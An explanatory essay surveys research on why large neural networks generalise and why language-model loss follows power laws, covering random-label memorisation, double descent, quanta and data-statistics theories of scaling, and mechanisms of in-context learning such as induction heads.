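Textbooks led readers to expect that a network with far too many parameters would memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that large image networks could memorise their training examples, which ruled out an inability to memorise as the reason they did well on new photographs. The researchers replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks on the result without adjusting any settings. The table gives the results for a network with 1.6 million parameters, about 33 for each of the 50,000 training photographs.

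| Labels | Precautions against overfitting | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Two | 100% | 89.1% |
| Real | Neither | 100% | 85.8% |
| Random | Neither | 100% | 9.8% |

One network memorised 50,000 random labels. Guessing would have got only 10% of them right. Memorising them took only slightly longer than learning the real labels. On a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network memorised 95% of the random labels. Networks could even memorise labels for images of pure noise.

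The theories of the time used a network's flexibility to bound the gap between its training error and test error. Those bounds are useless for a network that can fit any labels, because it is as flexible as possible. The precautions could not be the explanation either, since they made a difference of only about three percentage points. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that it does not help to suppose the networks effectively consider only simple rules, because they would then have failed to fit the random labels.

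The same network, trained in the same way, generalised well from real labels and not at all from random ones, so any explanation has to involve the data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the network memorised the wrong ones but still learned from the right ones, and its accuracy on new photographs fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. They ruled out several explanations but offered only a hint of a new one, which was that the usual training method favours solutions with small coefficients in simple linear models.

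*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) explains why a bigger model might generalise better. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through ten given points, and it may have to swing wildly between them. Infinitely many polynomials with a thousand coefficients pass through the same points, and some of them are smooth. If training tends to find the smooth ones, the larger model will predict an eleventh point better. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post on the blog Windows on Theory by one of the researchers who followed up this work, shows a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passes through every training point and stays close to the true curve.

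On this account, the error on new data falls as a model grows, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, and then falls again. Belkin and colleagues called this "double descent". They trained simple models on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and found that a model with 10,000 adjustable features was no better than guessing. Larger models did much better and eventually beat the best of the small ones.

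Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same pattern in modern networks, including transformers. They also saw error fall, rise and fall again during a single training run. Ilya Sutskever co-wrote the paper. OpenAI's summary, *Deep double descent*, notes that extra data can make a model worse. A larger training set takes more parameters to fit, so adding data can move a model that was past the peak in error back onto it.

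This work appeared before GPT-3 and gave people a respectable reason to build very large networks, but it explains little about GPT-3. Belkin and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least as many parameters as training examples to reach the double descent peak, and many more if each example has many possible answers. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it was far short of the peak. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, including OpenAI's and DeepMind's. They suggest that ordinary precautions against overfitting may suppress it. Double descent is also not specific to neural networks, since *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*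 (2025) reproduces it with a linear model.

A simpler explanation is that large language models like GPT-3 had little opportunity to overfit, because they rarely saw the same text twice. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that GPT-3 made only about half a pass through its training text. It saw some sources, such as Wikipedia, a few times, but most passages at most once. A model has to predict a new passage before it can learn from it, so its training loss on new passages measures how well it does on unseen text. Memorising a passage helps later only if the passage appears again. Overfitting was a much greater concern for GPT-1, which went through its training books a hundred times.

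That does not explain why a network learns a rule instead of many fragments. The essay suggests that a large network contains countless smaller models that compete to predict the text. Those that memorise are simple and learn fastest, so they predict best at first. But no table can hold every sum on the web, and with enough text a sub-model that can add predicts better than one that stores examples.

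Gwern wrote this after seeing GPT-3's arithmetic. The nearest thing to a test of the idea is "grokking", which other researchers described in 2022. They saw small networks memorise a set of sums or similar problems and then, much later in training, suddenly start solving new ones. This shows that a network can move from memorising to using a rule. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that researchers have seen grokking mostly on small artificial datasets, and that attempts to find it in realistic settings have failed.

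### Why loss falls as a power law

The simplest explanation of the power law assumes that text contains a very long list of patterns, a few of them common and most of them rare. Rank the patterns by how often they matter, and suppose that the frequency of the k-th is proportional to

k^−(1+a),

where a is a positive number. A model that has learned the n commonest patterns makes errors only on the rest. Adding up their frequencies gives

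remaining error ∝ n^−a.

If a is 0.5, learning four times as many patterns halves the error. With 100 patterns learned, about 7.7% of cases still depend on a pattern the model lacks. That share falls to 3.8% with 400 patterns and 1.9% with 1,600. This result depends on the long tail of rare patterns. If each pattern were half as common as the one before, learning ten more would divide the error by about a thousand, and more computing power would soon bring little further improvement.

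Marcus Hutter, who had put up the prize for compressing Wikipedia, worked out a version of this for training data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, imagined a program that stores every labelled item it sees and fails only on items it has never seen. For frequencies like those above, its error after D examples falls as

D^−a/(1+a).

When a is 0.5, the exponent is one third, so halving the error takes eight times as much data. Standard theory had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1 for any model with a fixed, finite number of things to learn, but the exponents measured for language were much smaller. Hutter concluded that explaining them requires data of unlimited complexity, in which there is always something new to learn.

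His program cannot generalise at all, and he called it "totally unrealistic" as a model of deep learning, but its learning curve still follows a power law. A smoothly falling loss is therefore no evidence that a network has understood anything, since a lookup table could produce the same curve.

It is also hard to say what the patterns are. They cannot simply be words, because the most common word in English is about twice as frequent as the second and three times as frequent as the third. That makes *a* roughly zero, and at zero the formula predicts no improvement. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the patterns are pieces of knowledge or skill, called "quanta", that a network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most useful ones first. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, loss falls with model size *N*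 as *N*^−*a*. For data, they get the same exponent as Hutter, *a*/(1+*a*). Their theory would explain why loss falls smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly, because the loss averages over a huge number of small jumps.

They first built an artificial task that satisfied the assumptions. It had 500 subtasks, each of which was to determine whether a particular set of three digits contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed the formula with a equal to 0.4. Small networks learned the subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, and their total loss followed a power law.

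Results from real language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues examined the Pythia models, a public family that EleutherAI had trained on the same text. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.083 across the six smaller models. The researchers left out the largest because it did not fit. Loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, as the theory predicts, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting such a token takes many quanta, but conceded that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation.

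To count the quanta, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those for which training would have changed similar parameters. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a numbered sequence. If the theory is right, group sizes should fall with rank k as k^−1.08. The researchers measured k^−1.24, put the uncertainty in the exponent at 0.2 or more, and considered the two figures compatible. But the effect of model size depends on a, the amount by which the exponent's size exceeds 1. A tenfold increase in model size would remove 17% of the avoidable loss if a is 0.08 and 42% if it is 0.24. The test cannot distinguish between these values, so it provides very little evidence for the theory.

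The theory also links two exponents that others had measured separately. If the exponent for model size is a, the exponent for data has to be a/(1+a).

| Source of the exponents | Model size, measured | Data, implied by the theory | Data, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| DeepMind, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The theory requires the exponent for data to be smaller than the exponent for model size. OpenAI's measurements contradict this and DeepMind's agree with it, but in both cases the theory predicts a lower data exponent than the one measured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory also usually predicts too low an exponent for the number of training steps.

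Later theorists tried to drop some of these assumptions. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law frequencies of the subtasks instead of assuming them, and concludes that networks learn many subtasks gradually and in parallel, which fits the Pythia results better. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model that predicts each token from only the previous one and has limited capacity to represent the vocabulary. Its formulas closely match the model's measured loss on two collections of real text, but the model is far simpler than GPT-3.

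In a rival, geometric explanation, a network approximates a smooth function of d quantities by dividing the space of possible inputs into small cells, with one parameter for each. Halving the width of the cells takes 2^d times as many parameters, so the error falls as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of parameters. OpenAI's exponent of 0.076 would correspond to about 13 dimensions. In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan refined this argument, using the number of dimensions that the data effectively occupy inside a trained network, and Hutter credits them with confirming it by experiment. This explanation also predicts a power law, but without needing a list of rare patterns, so observing a power law is not enough to tell which of the two explanations is right.

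### Predicting the exponent from the text

The best test of such a theory is whether it can predict the steepness of a scaling curve without using the curve itself. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) did this for the effect of training data. It starts from the observation that a model can use distant words only if it has trained on enough text to learn that they matter.

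They measured two properties of the text. The connection between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^−β. The uncertainty about the next token also shrinks as a reader sees more of the preceding text, and the part that can still be removed falls as n^−γ. In a sample of P tokens, chance produces spurious connections of a strength proportional to P^−1/2. A model can therefore detect real connections only up to the distance at which they become as weak as the noise, which is

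n* ∝ P^1/(2β).

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the avoidable loss falls as

P^−γ/(2β).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT models, the measured values of γ and β are 0.325 and 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. Doubling the distance over which a model can use context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes a fifth of the avoidable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. When transformers were trained from scratch on different amounts of each text, their loss fell with exponents that matched the predictions within the margins of error.

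No earlier theory had managed such a prediction for real language, and Cagnetta and colleagues did not adjust anything to make the curves fit. The prediction does depend slightly on trained models, because counting words cannot measure how uncertain a reader is after twenty tokens of context. They therefore estimated γ from the losses of their best models, and checked that models of other designs gave similar values. On the Wikipedia text, the connections between tokens weaken at one rate up to a distance of about 32 tokens and at another rate beyond it, and they used the first rate.

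The main limitation is scale. Their models could use only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences, whereas current commercial models read more than 100,000 tokens at a time and train on trillions. The formula also applies only when data is the limit, so it does not give the exponent for model size or compute.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that starts from Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. Under certain conditions, this implies that a growing text keeps introducing new words at a predictable, slowing rate. If each new word carries some new information, the text never becomes fully predictable from a finite sample, and the loss of any model that learns from it can fall no faster than a certain power law.

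The result limits how fast models can improve but does not predict how fast they will. Under the usual estimate of how quickly text yields new information, the exponent should be at most 0.2 for data and 0.25 for model size. OpenAI's figures are well under these limits. DeepMind's are above them, at 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size, which should be impossible if the estimate holds for DeepMind's training text. Dębowski notes that published exponents vary enormously between experiments, and doubts that a derivation like his can account for all of them. His proof also assumes that each token refers to one of infinitely many independent facts, an assumption he describes as highly idealised.

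In early 2026 Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov trained models on artificial sequences, such as random walks through a network of points, that had no explicit power law in them. The loss still followed a power law. This result, which Cagnetta and colleagues mention, is awkward for all the theories that start from the statistics of text. The long tail of language may therefore be one of several sufficient causes of power-law scaling.

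### Why transformers and web text

If the regularity came only from the data, any reasonable network should show it, and to some extent different networks do. Baidu's 2017 curves came from recurrent networks, and different recurrent designs had nearly the same exponent. But when Kaplan and colleagues compared recurrent networks with transformers, the transformers pulled ahead as the models grew, because the recurrent networks' predictions stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens of a passage.

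Amodei drew on this when he told Patel in 2023 that the slope would be different for a recurrent network, because some things are very hard to represent without the ability to look far back. Cagnetta and colleagues' theory may explain why this ability would matter more with scale. If additional text helps mainly by making more distant words useful, a network that cannot retain those words gains less and less from it. They expect their formula to fail in the same way once the useful distance reaches the longest passage a model can process.

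This counts against the recurrent networks of the 2010s, but it does not show that only a transformer would have worked. When Cagnetta and colleagues measured how uncertainty falls with context, Mamba, a newer design that does not use attention, gave results consistent with those of the transformers. They think many deep networks may share the same exponents and differ only in the height of their curves. *The Scaling Hypothesis* likewise cites very plain networks without attention that do surprisingly well on many tasks once they are large enough.

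The transformer's more certain advantage is speed, since training can process all 2,048 tokens of a GPT-3 passage at once instead of one after another, but doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. Vaswani and colleagues designed the transformer for this speed, which they predicted correctly. The speed explains how OpenAI could afford to train a model as large as GPT-3 in 2020, but it doesn't explain why a model that large was worth training.

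Web text seems to have mattered because of its breadth. Some of the best evidence comes from video games, where researchers can generate as many levels as they like. *The Scaling Hypothesis* describes experiments in which programs trained on hundreds of levels learned each one separately and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen, because learning how to play had become easier than learning every level. A broad scrape of the web may have similarly made it easier for GPT-2 to learn general skills, as Amodei believes, though the essay made this comparison after GPT-2 had succeeded.

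More varied training text probably does not make loss fall faster. In the measurements by Cagnetta and colleagues, loss fell more steeply on the simple stories than on the more varied Wikipedia articles. The comparison covers only two collections, but the difference makes sense because simple text contains fewer rare things. A model trained only on children's stories could have a steadily falling loss and never learn to translate French. The variety of the text affects which abilities come with a lower loss, and the scaling theories cover almost none of that relationship.

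### Where in-context learning comes from

In-context learning, a model's use of examples in its prompt, was one of GPT-3's biggest surprises, but it had a precedent. Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind had worked on programs that learn by trial and error, and his team was surprised to find that the programs also learned how to learn. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes his view that this will occur in any system with a memory that trains on a series of related tasks: "it's something that just happens". Anyone who thought of web text as a series of related tasks could have applied this idea to language models before GPT-3, but they could not have used it to predict how large the model had to be.

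Xie and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, offered a mathematical account. Every document has some hidden character, such as being a biography or a vocabulary list, and a model that works out which kind it is reading will predict the rest better. The same habit lets it work out what a prompt is asking for:

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | prompt, task) × P(task | prompt).

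Suppose a model initially gives a passage a thousand times more probability of being ordinary prose than of being a list of translations. If each example fits a list of translations ten times better than it fits prose, the two become equally likely after three examples, and translation becomes a hundred times more likely after five. The five examples help the model identify the task as translation into French but don't teach it any French, which is how nostalgebraist interpreted GPT-3's translations.

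To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents with hidden characters of this kind. Transformers and recurrent networks trained on these documents both learned from examples in the prompt. Larger models learned better from the examples than smaller ones, even at the same loss. The theory did not predict this result, which also fits poorly with Du and colleagues' later finding that models with equal loss have nearly equal abilities. The theory is also weakest where GPT-3 was most surprising, because it explains how a model recognises a task it has met before, not how it learns a new one such as the made-up arithmetic that nostalgebraist proposed as a test.

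Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They gave networks sequences of handwritten characters with labels, followed by a character to label. A network could do this either by remembering the character's label from training or by finding it in the sequence. Networks learned to use the sequence when repeats of a character tended to occur close together, and when there were very many characters, most of them rare. Language shares these properties. A surname, for example, may appear many times in one news story and rarely elsewhere.

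A network that got good at one of the two ways of solving the task was usually poor at the other. It could do both when the character frequencies had a long tail, as word frequencies do. The long tail, which may explain the power law, may therefore also help explain in-context learning. Recurrent networks never learned to use the sequence in these experiments, though they did in those of Xie and colleagues, and Botvinick expected anything with a memory to do so. Whether attention is necessary seems to depend on the task.

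Neither study describes what happens inside the network. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) identified a mechanism that uses two attention layers. The first layer gives each token a record of the token before it. The second finds an earlier token whose record matches the current token and copies that earlier token as the prediction. If "Janelle Okafor" appears early in a story, "Okafor" carries the record "Janelle", so at the next "Janelle" the mechanism raises the probability of "Okafor". It works even for names that were not in the training data. In larger models, similar mechanisms seem to match words with similar meanings as well as identical words, which could help a model follow the pattern of the examples in a prompt.

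These "induction heads" form during a short period early in training. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, and this improved abruptly in the same period. Models with only one layer cannot form induction heads, and they showed no such improvement. When the researchers altered the design so that one-layer models could form them, the improvement appeared. Removing the heads from small models also destroyed much of the ability. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to a curve, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect changed too. For large models, they showed only that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

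Michaud and colleagues found this work encouraging because induction heads are a distinct part that appears suddenly and recurs in models of many sizes, much like the quanta they propose. But induction heads don't explain why the largest GPT-3 model was much better than smaller ones at unfamiliar puzzles, such as removing stray punctuation from a word. Small models form induction heads too, and by Olsson and colleagues' measure they gain about as much from context as large ones.

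### What still has no explanation

In August 2023 Patel asked Amodei why scaling works. Amodei replied that "we still don't know" and called it "almost entirely an empirical fact". He offered a rough explanation, warning that he was waving his hands. A model first learns broad regularities, such as the parts of speech, and then increasingly subtle ones, so each tenfold increase in scale lets the model capture a bit more of a long tail. This is the same idea as Hutter's and Michaud's. Amodei could not explain why the improvement was so smooth with either more parameters or more data.

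Researchers can now explain in more than outline why additional data improves models, at least for small models and short passages. They have several theories that fit the effect of adding parameters, but no agreed way to choose between them. Dębowski writes that nobody seems to have derived the scaling law for compute, the one companies use to plan their spending.

Predicting when a model will gain a particular ability is further off. Amodei told Patel that he did not understand what happens inside a model when it suddenly becomes able to add. Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, which would show its place in the list of quanta. That would require a reliable way to identify the skills in a network and count their uses, but they describe their own method as neither very principled nor scalable.
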